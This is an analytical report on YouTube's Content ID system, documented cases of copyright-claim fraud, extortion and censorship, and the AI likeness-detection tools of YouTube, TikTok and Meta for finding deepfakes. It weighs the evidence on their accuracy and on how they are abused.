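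The larger uncertainty is about people who never dispute a claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, responded to YouTube's first report by arguing that uploaders stay silent out of fear. A dispute can lead to a removal request, a removal can lead to a strike, and strikes can lead to the loss of a channel that may be someone's living. One music reviewer told the group about accepting every claim rather than spending months fighting, and losing most or all of the direct income from the videos as a result. Chris Person, who had once had to rebuild his channel of video-game clips, said he would do anything to avoid doing so again.

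These accounts come from creators who spoke to a campaigning organisation, so they cannot show how common the fear is. YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023 provide a partial check. Uploaders challenged about 4.27 million claims, and 13,486 of these challenges ended in a copyright removal after a failed appeal. That is about one in 317, so disputing a claim was much less risky than many creators seem to believe. But another 68,347 failed appeals ended with the uploader cancelling the appeal or deleting the video. Claimants can schedule a removal seven days ahead, which gives an uploader time to back down and avoid a strike. Some who backed down probably realised they were wrong, but EFF's explanation would also predict this pattern.

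When a claimant rejected their first dispute, 94% of uploaders did not appeal, although more than half of all appeals in that period succeeded. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases, so the others would probably have won less often. Still, at least some of the 1.3 million disputes that ended there were probably valid.

Uploaders have reasons besides fear not to dispute a claim. One who earns nothing from a holiday video has little to gain by removing someone else's advertisements from it. Others may mute a song they had the right to use because that is quicker than disputing the claim. YouTube counts claims that end in such edits as unchallenged, so a wrongful claim that made someone cut lawful material can look the same as a correct one.

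Lawyers and policy specialists have drawn opposite conclusions from the same numbers. In the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* (2021), Paul Keller calculated that Content ID had produced at least 2.2 million unjustified actions in half a year. He thought the real number was probably much higher, citing research by Jennifer Urban and colleagues that few people use complaint procedures even when a platform has removed a lawful upload. A reply on the same blog, *YouTube’s first Copyright Transparency Report 2021*, objected that famous mistakes give a distorted picture and that Content ID's rate of unjustified claims looked very low. It also acknowledged that some wrongful claims go undisputed and warned that YouTube is not neutral, since it chooses what to publish.

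A later Kluwer Copyright Blog post, *YouTube’s Transparency Report (July 2023 – December 2023)*, concluded that the data did not support fears of over-blocking, mainly because owners monetised most claims and left the videos up. But it also described the roughly 2.7 million reversed claims as abusive, which goes too far, since a reversal can result from an honest mistake or a missed deadline.

As Keller argues, even a tiny percentage of a billion claims can affect many people, though he can't be sure that all 2.2 million claims were unjustified. His critics are right that the figures don't show widespread error, but the figures don't rule it out either. To find out how common errors are, researchers need uploads for which they already know whether a claim would be justified.

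### Testing Content ID with known music

Early large-scale studies had to examine platforms from the outside. *Playing with machines* (Gray and Suzor, 2020) used machine learning to study copyright removals on YouTube, and Erickson and Kretschmer examined takedowns in 2018. Such studies are now mainly of historical interest because data on removed videos doesn't include the much larger number of claims that leave a video up and redirect its income.

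Arnórsson and colleagues got round this by privately uploading 15,740 videos of their own, each with a blank screen and a musical soundtrack. They could see whether Content ID had scanned each video, who had claimed it, in which countries, and what the claimant wanted to do with it. They reported the results in a preliminary draft in July 2026, but made some of the uploads as early as 2023.

Their most useful step was to separate matching accuracy, which is how often a claim names the right piece of music, from enforcement accuracy, which is whether Content ID claims the music it should and leaves the rest alone. A system can have high matching accuracy but poor enforcement accuracy.

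The researchers tested commercial music with 4,000 excerpts of 30 seconds each, all from recordings under copyright. Content ID claimed 2,186 of them and named the right work in 97.9% of cases. But it left the other 1,814 unclaimed, about 45% of the sample. To see how much of this gap the technology could explain, the researchers divided the rate of correct claims by the share of recordings that the software should be able to detect when it has a usable reference. They took that share from tests Google engineers had published in 2007, which put it between 90% and 99.7%:

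(0.979 × 0.547) ÷ 0.997 ≈ 54%

(0.979 × 0.547) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 59%

Even under the less favourable assumption about the software, about 40% of the recordings it should have been able to detect did not receive a correct claim. The more likely explanations are that Content ID had no reference file or that the owner had chosen not to enforce its rights, which would not be a mistake by Content ID.

Content ID claimed about 90% of recordings from the three major labels and their subsidiaries, but only about half of recordings from other labels. The most popular independent tracks were 67 percentage points more likely to attract a claim than the least popular, compared with a difference of about 25 points for the major labels. The technology was the same for everyone, so the most likely cause is that the major labels had registered nearly everything they owned, while independent labels had registered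 only part of their catalogues. A likeness system would have a similar weakness if famous people enrolled and others did not.

Content ID also claimed music that it should not have. The researchers uploaded 790 recordings of classical works, many from concerts at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The compositions were in the public domain, and the performers or publishers had released the recordings under licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. The system claimed 359 of the recordings, or 45%.

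Most of those claims named the right composition, so the researchers put matching accuracy for this group at 92.6%, but every claim named the wrong recording. For instance, Content ID might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a 2010 recording by someone else. The researchers could see only the references' labels, not their audio, so some of these errors may have come from mislabelled files. Other claims rested on false information about who had written the music, including what looked like deliberate fraud.

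The audit's most relevant finding for likeness detection may be that Content ID is very good at recognising a recording it already has, but did much worse with a different recording that closely resembled one in its database, such as another pianist's version of the same piece. A face or voice matcher constantly has to deal with such close resemblances. The comparison is only suggestive, since music fingerprints and likeness templates measure different things.

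The last test, on national borders, used 630 early twentieth-century compositions that were still under copyright in the European Union, though some had entered the public domain in the United States. Shostakovich's First Symphony, for example, is now free to use in the United States, while his Fifth is not. Of the claims on works in the American public domain, 49% still applied in the United States, compared with 62% for works still under American copyright. Among works by the same composer, the difference shrank to 6 to 10 percentage points. Owners seem to choose where claims apply for a composer's whole catalogue at once instead of checking each work.

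The audit shows that wrongful claims can be a severe problem for one kind of upload while the overall reversal rate stays below 1%. Better matching alone would not solve this problem, because many of the errors came from what owners had told YouTube about their rights. The audit does not show that 45% of all Content ID claims are wrongful. Its classical recordings were a deliberately difficult sample, and most claims concern modern commercial music. It also left out films, fair use and attempts to evade the system.

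### What monetisation contributes

Copyright owners chose to monetise more than 90% of Content ID claims in 2025. In the audit's sample of commercial music, they ran advertisements on 94.9% of the claimed videos, blocked 5.0% and only tracked the rest. YouTube had paid rights holders more than $12 billion through the system by December 2024. For most copyright owners, Content ID therefore works more like an automatic licence, paid for with the video's advertising income, than a removal tool.

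This arrangement makes mistakes less harmful. If a label wrongly monetises the travel vlogger's video, she may lose some income, but her audience can still watch it. The label has a reason to leave infringing videos up, because popular ones earn it money. That income also helps pay the staff who supply references and answer disputes, and many Content ID partners have a dedicated team for this work. YouTube also benefits, because it keeps a video it can sell advertisements on.

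The 90% figure for claims that owners monetise slightly overstates the share that leave a video on view. YouTube blocks vertical videos of between one and three minutes if they have any active Content ID claim, even when the owner has chosen to monetise. YouTube's published totals do not show how large the difference is.

Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that a successful likeness claim blocks the video, gives the channel no strike and offers the claimant no share of the revenue. A mistaken claim can therefore block a lawful video for everyone. A politician who dislikes a parody gains nothing by leaving it up, whereas a record label can earn money from one through Content ID.

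Delays also matter more when a video is taken down. Under Content ID, a monetised video stays up while the claimant takes up to 30 days to respond to a dispute, and YouTube holds the income. A satire of yesterday's ministerial speech would lose most of its audience if it were offline for a month. YouTube already lets some uploaders whose videos are blocked under Content ID go straight to the seven-day appeal.

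Content ID's ability to search uploads automatically and process a very large number of claims in a standard way carries over to likeness detection, but its low dispute rate probably won't. Someone whose video has been removed has more reason to object than someone who has lost a few dollars, and may be less afraid to do so if disputing a claim can't lead to a strike. Likeness claims could therefore attract many more disputes than copyright claims, even if they were just as accurate.

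The closest comparison would be with Content ID claims that block videos. Fewer than 10% of the 2.5 billion claims in 2025 were for blocking or tracking, which could still be well over 100 million. YouTube's breakdown for late 2023 lists 94,343 blocking claims that uploaders appealed directly, but it combines all other disputes, whether the claimant had blocked the video or only placed ads on it. Separate figures for blocked videos would show much better what to expect when blocking is the only remedy.

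## How copyright claims have been abused and evaded

Some wrongful claims look deliberate. In the audit's test with classical recordings, which nobody should have been able to claim, LatinAutorPerf appeared in 81 of the 417 claims, more than twice as many as any other claimant. Arnórsson and colleagues write that it asserts rights in music it does not own. One claim listed a Haydn composition as the work of Béla Bartók, who was born 72 years after Haydn died. The researchers consider the pattern consistent with fraud, though it does not prove intent.

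An earlier summary of the research by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, blamed "copyright trolls" for the 45% rate of wrongful claims. The later figures support a weaker conclusion, since LatinAutorPerf appeared in only about a fifth of the claims and many of the others came from mistaking one recording for another. Court records and news reports show more clearly how deliberate abuse works.

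### Claiming other people's music

Jose Teran and Webster Batista ran a company called MediaMuv that collected royalties on songs it did not own. Batista admitted that they looked for Latin music that nobody was yet monetising on YouTube and claimed it as their own. MediaMuv had no access to Content ID, so it worked through a trusted company that did, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. In April 2017, MediaMuv signed a contract with a royalty processor, declaring itself the creator and copyright holder of thousands of songs.

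YouTube users noticed within weeks, and on 17 May 2017 one of them complained on a Spanish-language help forum that MediaMuv was taking content from several channels. A moderator suggested a formal complaint through Content ID, but that process sends a dispute to the claimant first, which left Teran judging complaints about his own fraud. When an artist complained to the royalty processor instead, Teran told the company that the artist could deal with him directly or argue before a federal judge. Phoenix New Times' *Federal Indictment Alleges “YouTube Thieves” Scammed Music Artists* reports that MediaMuv had moved on to video-game soundtracks by 2019. Prosecutors brought charges in November 2021, four and a half years after the forum complaint.

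Teran and Batista falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Arizona (*MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties*, 2023). The court sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46. Roughly 800 artists came forward, and the court ordered the two men to pay $3.37 million in restitution, about a seventh of what they had taken.

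This fraud could work even if Content ID recognised every song correctly, because the system sent the money to whoever had registered the song. More accurate matching would have made the fraud more profitable by finding more videos to claim.

In January 2026 Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, found AI-generated covers of her songs on her own Spotify profile. In a separate incident, someone made copyright claims on her YouTube videos through Vydia, a music distributor with access to Content ID. The songs had been in the public domain for more than a century, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026).

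In October 2026, Media Nov Records claimed copyright over writer and musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) describes it as a 50-second version she made during the pandemic. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov ignored her, but it dropped the claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media. The company said the video had earned no revenue and had no views. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) notes that the video had 125,000 views.

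### Extortion by takedown notice

In January 2019, Christopher Brady of Omaha used YouTube's public web form, which does not require Content ID, to report two videos each from Kenzo and ObbyRaidz, who made Minecraft videos. According to YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019), he used several false identities, declared under penalty of perjury that he owned the videos, and linked to other copies as proof. YouTube removed the videos and put strikes on both channels.

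Brady then asked ObbyRaidz for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin, and Kenzo for $300 or $200, threatening to file more notices if they refused. YouTube generally closes a channel after a third strike, so each creator had to choose between making a fairly small payment and risking a channel with thousands of subscribers. YouTube learned of the scheme only when the two creators went public, and then restored the videos and removed the strikes.

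That summer Brady filed four more false notices, against a user called Cxlvxn. To contest a notice, an uploader has to supply a name, address and telephone number, which YouTube passes to the complainant. Cxlvxn did this on 4 July. Six days later he reported that someone had "swatted" him by making a hoax emergency call to send armed police to his home. YouTube inferred from the timing that Brady was responsible, but the case settled before a court could test this.

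YouTube traced at least 15 online identities to Brady. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000*, he agreed to pay $25,000 and stop sending false notices, and admitted in a public apology that he had sent dozens. It was unclear whether his targets would receive compensation.

Likeness claims would give someone like Brady less leverage because, as Rijo reported, they carry no strike. They also bring in no advertising revenue, so a company like MediaMuv would have nothing to steal. But some abusers only want to take a video offline, and a likeness claim can do that.

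### Takedowns aimed at critics and rivals

Copyright notices can hide accurate reporting. Waugh (2026) reports in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that spurious notices have led Google to remove thousands of news articles from its search results. The articles can remain on the publishers' sites, but people searching Google for the subject may never find them.

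Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false notice that briefly worked against a story about a firm that helps websites rank higher in searches. Such notices appeal to senders because the material disappears first, and the publisher then has to go through a slow process to get it back. In *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges* (2026), Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation makes a similar point about companies and public figures who want to remove parody or criticism.

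Business rivals have the same incentive. In one lawsuit, a Florida publisher of dog-breed photo books accuses a competitor of hiring someone to get the publisher's Meta accounts banned. The contractor allegedly filed copyright notices against the publisher in the publisher's own name. Van der Sar reports in *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* that the contractor later offered to withdraw the notices and identify his client if the publisher took its pages down for 30 hours, so that he could collect his fee. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

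Likeness detection is probably more exposed to censorship than to the other abuses. Someone who uses copyright to suppress a news report usually has to falsely claim to own it. A politician who wants a genuine interview taken down could pass any identity check, because the face in it is theirs, and would only have to lie about the footage being AI-made.

### Claims on sound that nobody owns

In 2015 Sebastian Tomczak, who blogs about sound and technology, uploaded ten hours of white noise, a steady hiss that contains many frequencies at equal intensity. By early January 2018 the video had five copyright claims. Gizmodo Australia reported that they came from four claimants, one of whom had claimed two different sections of the static. All four chose to leave the video up and take its advertising income, according to EFF's *Ten Hours of Static Gets Five Copyright Notices*.

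Two recordings of white noise differ at every instant but sound the same, so a matcher designed to ignore small differences can confuse them. That is probably what happened here, and it need not have involved fraud. YouTube lists indistinct sound effects and nature sounds among the reference files that cause invalid claims. It also describes a news channel that supplied NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference and ended up claiming videos from other broadcasters and from NASA itself.

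A likeness system could have a similar problem with stock voices. If a voice actor licenses a synthetic voice to a text-to-speech company, thousands of people might use it to narrate their videos. A voice matcher could correctly link all of those videos to the actor, but every claim against them would be wrongful if the licence covered the use.

### How uploaders evade matching

Uploaders also try to evade copyright claims by altering the sound or picture of a recording so that the software no longer recognises it. YouTube adjusts its matching in response, and the uploaders try something else. YouTube acknowledges that there is a limit to how tolerant the software can be, because software that matches heavily altered copies may also claim works that are merely similar.

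Likeness detection involves the same choice, with one advantage. An impersonator can change only so much before viewers stop recognising the person, and a fake endorsement from someone unrecognisable is of little use to a scammer. But people can recognise a face or voice in quite poor recordings, so many fakes may convince viewers and still evade the software.

### Abuse rates and access

YouTube publishes the share of removal requests that its reviewers reject as abusive, meaning that they were probably deliberate false claims of ownership. Anyone can use the public web form, while fewer people have access to the Copyright Match Tool. The figures for early 2021 come from Plagiarism Today, and the rest come from YouTube's reports.

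| Period | Public web form | Copyright Match Tool |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | over 8% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2022 | over 5% | 0.3% or lower |
| July–December 2022 | over 5% | 0.5% or lower |
| July–December 2023 | 6.17% | 0.96% |

YouTube also has an Enterprise Webform for experienced claimants who send many requests. Its abuse rate in late 2023 was 0.00%. YouTube says the public web form's abuse rate in that period was more than 10 times higher than the rate for all the other removal tools combined. It was about six times higher than the rate for the Copyright Match Tool alone.

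In 2025, more than 6% of removal requests made through YouTube's web form were again abusive. The number of counter notifications TorrentFreak reports for that year implies about 2.7 million removals through the form. If YouTube granted the same share of requests as in late 2023, people made about 3.1 million requests, nearly 190,000 of them abusive.

The right-hand column of the table also rises about sevenfold in two and a half years. In October 2021, YouTube gave automatic access to the Copyright Match Tool to anyone who had submitted a valid removal request. By YouTube's count, over 2 million channels had access by June 2022 and more than 2.5 million by the end of that year. Wider access may have led to more abuse, though reviewers may also have got better at spotting it.

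These rates include only the abuse that reviewers caught. Brady's notices initially succeeded, so YouTube would have counted them as ordinary removals at the time. The rates also exclude Content ID claims, so a fraud like MediaMuv's would not appear in them.

YouTube uses the comparison to justify limiting Content ID to a few thousand partners. In a court case brought by a copyright owner who wanted a custom version of the system, YouTube and Google argued that such tools can let people take revenue that belongs to others. The companies have a financial motive to argue this, since vetting more partners would cost them money, but the evidence broadly supports them. However, the limit hurts honest small copyright owners, who are shut out of the system.

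Restricting access reduces the number of potential abusers but does not limit the damage each can do. MediaMuv, for example, claimed 50,000 songs. Intermediaries also weaken the restriction, because a vetted company can pass on claims from clients it has barely checked.

Arnórsson and colleagues suggest giving smaller copyright owners broad access to matching and reporting, but requiring stronger proof for the power to block videos or collect revenue. This would suit likeness detection well, because everyone needs to search for fakes but not everyone needs the power to block a video automatically.

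### What made the abuse possible

Weak proof of ownership mattered most in the MediaMuv case, where two men with no rights in the music got access to the system with just a signed contract. Brady needed only a declaration on a web form. Likeness tools can at least check identity more thoroughly when someone enrols.

Copyright claims were also easy to file, and AI has now made each notice even easier to send. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes monitoring firms that use AI to send copyright reports in bulk, which takes up staff time the company could spend on genuine complaints.

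Disputing a claim is much harder than making one. EFF notes that filing a counter notification can intimidate people because it requires them to hand over identifying information, and Cxlvxn's experience suggests that this fear is reasonable. YouTube also declined to forward about 76% of the counter notifications it received over removals in late 2023, because they lacked required details or did not explain the uploader's right to use the material.

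Most false claimants risked little. Media Nov could simply withdraw its claim once a reporter asked about it. YouTube says it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools, but Brady's many identities show how easily someone can return under another name. US law lets victims sue over knowingly false notices, though Techdirt's *Guy Who Tried To Extort YouTubers With Bogus DMCA Takedowns* (2019) calls that provision "effectively a dead letter".

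These cases do not show how common such abuse is. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, found that publishing a complaint is one of the main ways creators challenge YouTube's decisions. The known cases therefore overrepresent people with an audience or a journalist's attention, and probably omit those who quietly paid an extortionist.

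## The likeness tools of YouTube, TikTok and Meta

YouTube requires more proof from people who want to use its likeness detection than it did on its copyright form. Christopher Brady was able to extort Minecraft creators because that form accepted a false name and a declaration. An applicant for likeness detection must be over 18, agree to a biometric search, and supply a government-issued ID and a short selfie video. YouTube says in its help pages that the check can take up to five days.

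This should keep out most people with invented identities, but it doesn't cover everyone who can file a complaint. Once a channel's owner or manager has enrolled, its other managers and editors can review and report that person's matches without proving who they are. A busy performer may need that help, but it also means an employee could complain about a video the performer has never seen.

### How YouTube finds a match

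YouTube builds the likeness template partly from a person's earlier uploads, so someone who has never posted a video can supply only the selfie. François Marquis, the Montreal doctor who uses no social media, might therefore get a weaker template than a YouTuber with hundreds of videos. YouTube keeps the template for up to three years after the person last signs in, and deletes it if they turn the feature off.

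YouTube scans each video only when it is new, as Rijo points out. Suppose scammers post a fake of a doctor on Monday, she hears about it and applies to enrol on Wednesday, and YouTube approves her the following Monday. By then YouTube has scanned a week of uploads without her template. The tool could find later fakes, but she would have to search by hand for any posted before she was approved.

Matches go into a review queue, which the enrolled person can filter by views or channel size. The filters help someone with hundreds of matches. But a scam video may have few views in its first hours, when removing it would do the most good, so a person who checks only the most-watched matches could easily miss it.

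The queue can include genuine footage, such as clips of the enrolled person's own videos posted on other channels, so that person has to help separate deepfakes from real footage. For each match, they can request removal as a privacy complaint, file a copyright request if the video reuses their own material, or archive the match, which leaves the video online.

### How YouTube decides a complaint

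In June 2024, before it introduced the likeness detection tool, YouTube changed its privacy rules so that people could ask it to remove realistic AI imitations of their face or voice. YouTube may give the uploader 48 hours to act first, according to Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos*. In Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025), Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, said that creators could already request such removals and that the new technology would "scale that protection". The tool therefore helps people find fakes, but it did not widen the range of videos that YouTube would remove.

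BetaNews' *YouTube may deem AI-generated content to be a privacy violation* lists factors that YouTube's reviewers consider, including whether the reported video is synthetic and whether the uploader has told viewers so. YouTube may also show reviewers a screenshot from the complainant's selfie video, which helps them confirm who appears in the reported video, but not whether the footage is AI-made or whether a sketch is satire.

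Two other YouTube rules cover some cases that likeness detection handles badly. The *Impersonation policy* forbids using someone's AI-generated likeness or voice to falsely imply that they own or authorise a channel's content, even if the channel discloses that it uses AI. In July 2026, YouTube clarified that AI personas posing as human experts on health, law, finance or politics cannot earn money on the platform, according to Stout's *Made on YouTube 2026*. That rule applies to invented doctors, whom likeness detection cannot find.

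### Who can enrol

YouTube opened the tool to different groups over about a year and a half. Most of the dates below come from Rijo, and the details for April 2026 come from YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | YouTube and Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a Hollywood talent agency, announce plans to test the tool with actors and athletes |
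| April 2025 | YouTube names its first creator testers, including MrBeast and Marques Brownlee |
| October 2025 | The first members of the YouTube Partner Program, whose channels can earn advertising revenue, get access |
| March 2026 | A pilot begins for government officials, political candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | Talent agencies, management companies and their clients become eligible, even if the client has no channel |
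| May 2026 | YouTube opens the tool to all eligible adults |

YouTube began the October rollout with creators who "may have the most immediate use for the tool" and planned to reach every monetised creator by January 2026, according to MacRumors (2025). YouTube declined to tell reporters who had access to the political pilot, or specifically whether President Trump did, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026).

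In May, YouTube spokesperson Jack Malon said that people new to the platform would have "the same level of protection" as those who had been uploading for a decade. Android Authority adds that YouTube has effectively no strict requirements for who counts as a creator. Newcomers have the same access, but they give YouTube fewer images for a template, so the protection may not be equal in practice.

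The May expansion let doctors such as Jonathan Shaw and Norman Swan enrol without belonging to the Partner Program. YouTube still describes the tool as experimental and does not offer it in every country. The age limit also excludes schoolchildren, including those whose classmates make fake nudes of them.

### Likeness claims

On 19 August 2026, a YouTube employee announced on the company's help forum that each video's Copyright menu would become a Claims menu, listing both Content ID claims and likeness claims. A likeness claim is a complaint that a video contains an altered or AI-made version of someone's face or voice. It can block the video completely, but it carries no strike or share of the revenue.

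The uploader can see who filed the claim and whose likeness it concerns. These may be different people, since a representative can file for the person depicted. A video that imitates several people can receive several claims. PPC Land, an advertising news site, notes that the uploader can only leave the claim in place or dispute it. Someone who receives a Content ID claim can often cut out the claimed material instead.

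YouTube accepts disputes on four grounds:

- **Explicit consent.** The uploader has documented, verified permission from the person to use their face or voice.
- **Parody, satire or public interest.** The video transforms the likeness for comedy or criticism, or uses it in a newsworthy context.
- **Content not altered or made with AI.** The recording is authentic and unedited.
- **Claimed content doesn't appear.** The video does not contain the named person's face or voice.

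A broadcaster could use the third ground to dispute a politician's false claim that a genuine interview is a deepfake. But YouTube's announcement included no timetable for reviewing disputes, so the broadcaster would not know how long the interview might stay offline.

The consent ground should protect a charity that has a signed agreement to dub a doctor's interview with AI. It may give less protection to a production company that bought a performer's rights from a former manager, because YouTube asks for the individual's permission.

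A serious fan film with an AI version of a famous actor fits none of the four grounds neatly, because it isn't a joke, a critique or news. Social Media Today expects YouTube to restrict most videos that fit none of them. If so, YouTube's rules would protect the actor more strongly than the law does in some places.

An AI label does not prevent a claim, because telling viewers that a likeness is synthetic is not the same as having its owner's permission. Making a video private or unlisted does not prevent a claim either. PPC Land warns that agencies could therefore receive claims against drafts they upload for client approval.

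In March 2026, YouTube said it was considering letting people earn money from detected uses of their likeness, as copyright owners do with Content ID. Payment would give some people a reason to leave harmless imitations online, but it would also give people a reason to file false claims, as MediaMuv did with music.

### Whether a person decides before YouTube blocks a video

Content ID can be set in advance to block a video before anyone has watched it. YouTube describes no such setting for likeness claims. PPC Land describes these claims as complaints filed by the depicted person or an authorised representative, so at least one person appears to make a decision before a video is blocked, though that person is the complainant or works for the complainant.

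It is less clear whether a YouTube employee always checks the claim before the video goes offline. Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you take down AI content that mimics your face* reported in 2024 that YouTube would review each privacy request manually. YouTube's help pages also describe an operations team that reviews removal requests. Both descriptions predate the August 2026 changes, and in announcing them YouTube did not specify whether a person reviews every claim or dispute.

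YouTube's rules allow a likeness claim against a private video, even though the person depicted normally cannot watch a stranger's private video. This makes it harder to work out how a claim starts. YouTube may let the enrolled person view the match, or it may start the claim some other way. I would not infer from the rule that software blocks videos by itself, but YouTube has not given enough detail to rule that out.

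Creators also have some reason to want proof that a person reads their disputes. In November 2025, several reported that YouTube had rejected their appeals within minutes. Those appeals predated the new dispute categories, so they don't show how YouTube handles likeness disputes.

### Whether voice matching is live

Reports from autumn 2026 disagree about whether YouTube's likeness detection already covered voices. Macdonald reported on 24 September that YouTube had added voice, but Stout wrote on 5 October, after YouTube's annual event for creators, that the company would add speaking voices later in the year. The most likely explanation is that YouTube announced the feature in September but had not yet released it. There is no clear report that speaking-voice detection had become generally available by early December.

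On 4 December, YouTube began rolling out its search for imitations of singing voices. Artists cannot yet earn money from the imitations it finds, according to *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026). Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's recorded-music business, told Flynn that artists first needed "control and choice", which might lead to other opportunities later.

Macdonald and Stout describe speaking-voice detection as a way to make matches more accurate, which suggests YouTube may use it mainly to confirm or reject a possible face match. It isn't clear that the planned feature would find a scam video that plays a doctor's cloned voice over pictures of pill bottles and shows no face. The doctor could still file a privacy complaint, but only after somebody told her about the video.

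### TikTok's tests

TikTok's tool works similarly. In July 2026 the company confirmed that it was testing likeness detection with "some" American creators. They had to pass an ID check and take a live selfie through Jumio, an identity-verification company, according to Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube’s Playbook on Deepfakes*. TikTok then searched new uploads for AI-made content with the creator's likeness and let the creator report any matches.

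TikTok presented the tool again at a safety event in London on 19 November. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026), an AFP news agency story, reported a gradual worldwide rollout to politicians and accounts with many followers. But Phelippeaux's *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d’IA générative* (2026), about the same event, reported that only a handful of creators had the feature so far and that TikTok would extend it in the coming months.

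YouTube accepts almost any adult in the countries where its tool works, while TikTok has concentrated on prominent accounts and on politicians before the 2027 elections in Italy, France and Greece. Covering prominent accounts makes sense because the political fakes that McGill University researchers found in Canada used influencers' faces. But Marquis apparently would not qualify for TikTok's protection, because he has no account and holds no political office.

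When an enrolled person reports a match, TikTok's safety staff investigate it (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*). The tool therefore helps a victim find a video sooner, but TikTok still decides whether the video breaks its rules. In David Taylor-Robinson's case, TikTok already had the reports and at first found no violation. AFP also notes that TikTok said last year that better technology would let it cut moderation jobs. If automated matching produces many more reports, the remaining staff could take longer to answer each one.

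Reports also differ on what TikTok does with people's data. In July a TikTok spokesperson said the company does not keep ID documents and uses facial information only for matching and finding unauthorised uses. Phelippeaux writes that TikTok does not store personal information, which is probably too broad, since TikTok needs some record of a face to compare with later uploads. TikTok acknowledges on its sign-up screens that the law may treat this facial information as biometric data.

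At the same event, TikTok announced a separate website where anyone can upload a file to check whether it was made with AI software from TikTok or its owner, ByteDance. The site looks for invisible watermarks and metadata from apps such as CapCut and Dreamina. People can use it without a TikTok account (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*). A positive result could help a victim show that a video is synthetic, but a negative one proves very little because the scammer could have used another company's software.

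### Meta's search for celebrity scams

Meta has focused more narrowly on fraud. Its *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* describes using face recognition to find scams that misuse people's images and to confirm account holders' identities. When Meta announced its first tests against celebrity scam advertisements in October 2024, it said that if its systems flagged an advertisement as a possible scam, they would compare the faces in it with the public figure's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. Meta would block the advertisement if the face matched and it concluded that the advertisement was a scam.

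This order avoids some of the problems with YouTube's method. Meta does not need the celebrity to review a queue, and a genuine television interview should not reach the face-matching stage unless something else about it looks fraudulent. Meta also doesn't have to prove that a picture is AI-made, so it can stop a real photograph of an actor beside an invented quotation, which YouTube's likeness detection is not designed to remove.

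But the face search can only help with advertisements that Meta's systems already suspect and people whose faces Meta has included. Shaw was well known among diabetes specialists but was not an international celebrity.

Meta says face recognition helps it stop scams "faster and more accurately", but this claim is about its own operations and doesn't measure how much fraud remains. Meta also acknowledges that scammers regularly look for ways around its systems. A sharp fall in advertisements with celebrities' faces could mean that sellers had switched to doctors' faces, as Kathy Sundstrom suspected. To show that the technology reduces fraud, Meta would need to count all scam advertisements, not just those with celebrities' faces.

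### Why YouTube receives few removal requests

YouTube's best-known result is also vague. In March 2026, the company told Axios that creators using likeness detection over the past year had flagged relatively few videos for removal. Hanif said this was because most matches turned out to be "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". He did not say how many matches or removal requests there were.

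Hanif may well be right about many of those matches, since a YouTuber could enjoy a fan's AI sketch or welcome the publicity. But the statement covers a period when the tool's users were mainly established creators and invited testers. Politicians and journalists were only just joining, and most other adults had to wait until May. The creators' experience is a poor guide to that of a doctor whose face is used to sell fake diabetes treatments, because she has no comparable reason to welcome publicity.

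The number of requests might also be low because few people had enrolled. Others may not have heard of the tool, or may not have wanted to give YouTube their ID and a biometric template. Low enrollment would explain a small total, but not why enrolled people asked YouTube to remove only a small share of the videos it showed them.

Reviewing matches may also be tiring. Someone whose queue is full of genuine clips might stop checking it, or archive everything without watching to the end. In either case, YouTube would receive no removal request, just as if the person had decided the videos were harmless. YouTube plans to let people enrol and act on alerts from their phones, according to Stout, which should make the task easier. If removal requests rise sharply afterwards without a rise in enrolment or matches, that would suggest the effort of reviewing had discouraged people.

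The most worrying possibility is that the tool missed many fakes. YouTube tells users who see no matches that this "simply indicates that we haven't detected unauthorized use of your visual likeness". That wording is accurate, but a user could take it to mean that no fakes exist. On the same help page, YouTube asks people to report altered videos that the tool has missed. During the period Hanif described, the tool searched only for faces, so creators would not have seen matches for videos that copied only their voice.

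The number of removal requests YouTube receives does not show what share of fakes get reported. Suppose strangers upload 60 fakes that enrolled creators would want removed. If the tool finds all 60 and the creators review every match, YouTube receives 60 requests. If strangers instead upload 600 such fakes and the tool finds 120, of which the creators review half, YouTube still receives 60 requests, but 540 fakes go unreported.

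Hanif could learn from creators' choices how they felt about the videos they reviewed, but not anything about the videos the tool never showed them. I think his explanation is plausible for established creators, but it is not evidence that harmful impersonation is rare on YouTube.

### The missing figures

Outsiders would need at least five figures to judge these tools, and neither YouTube nor TikTok publishes any of them:

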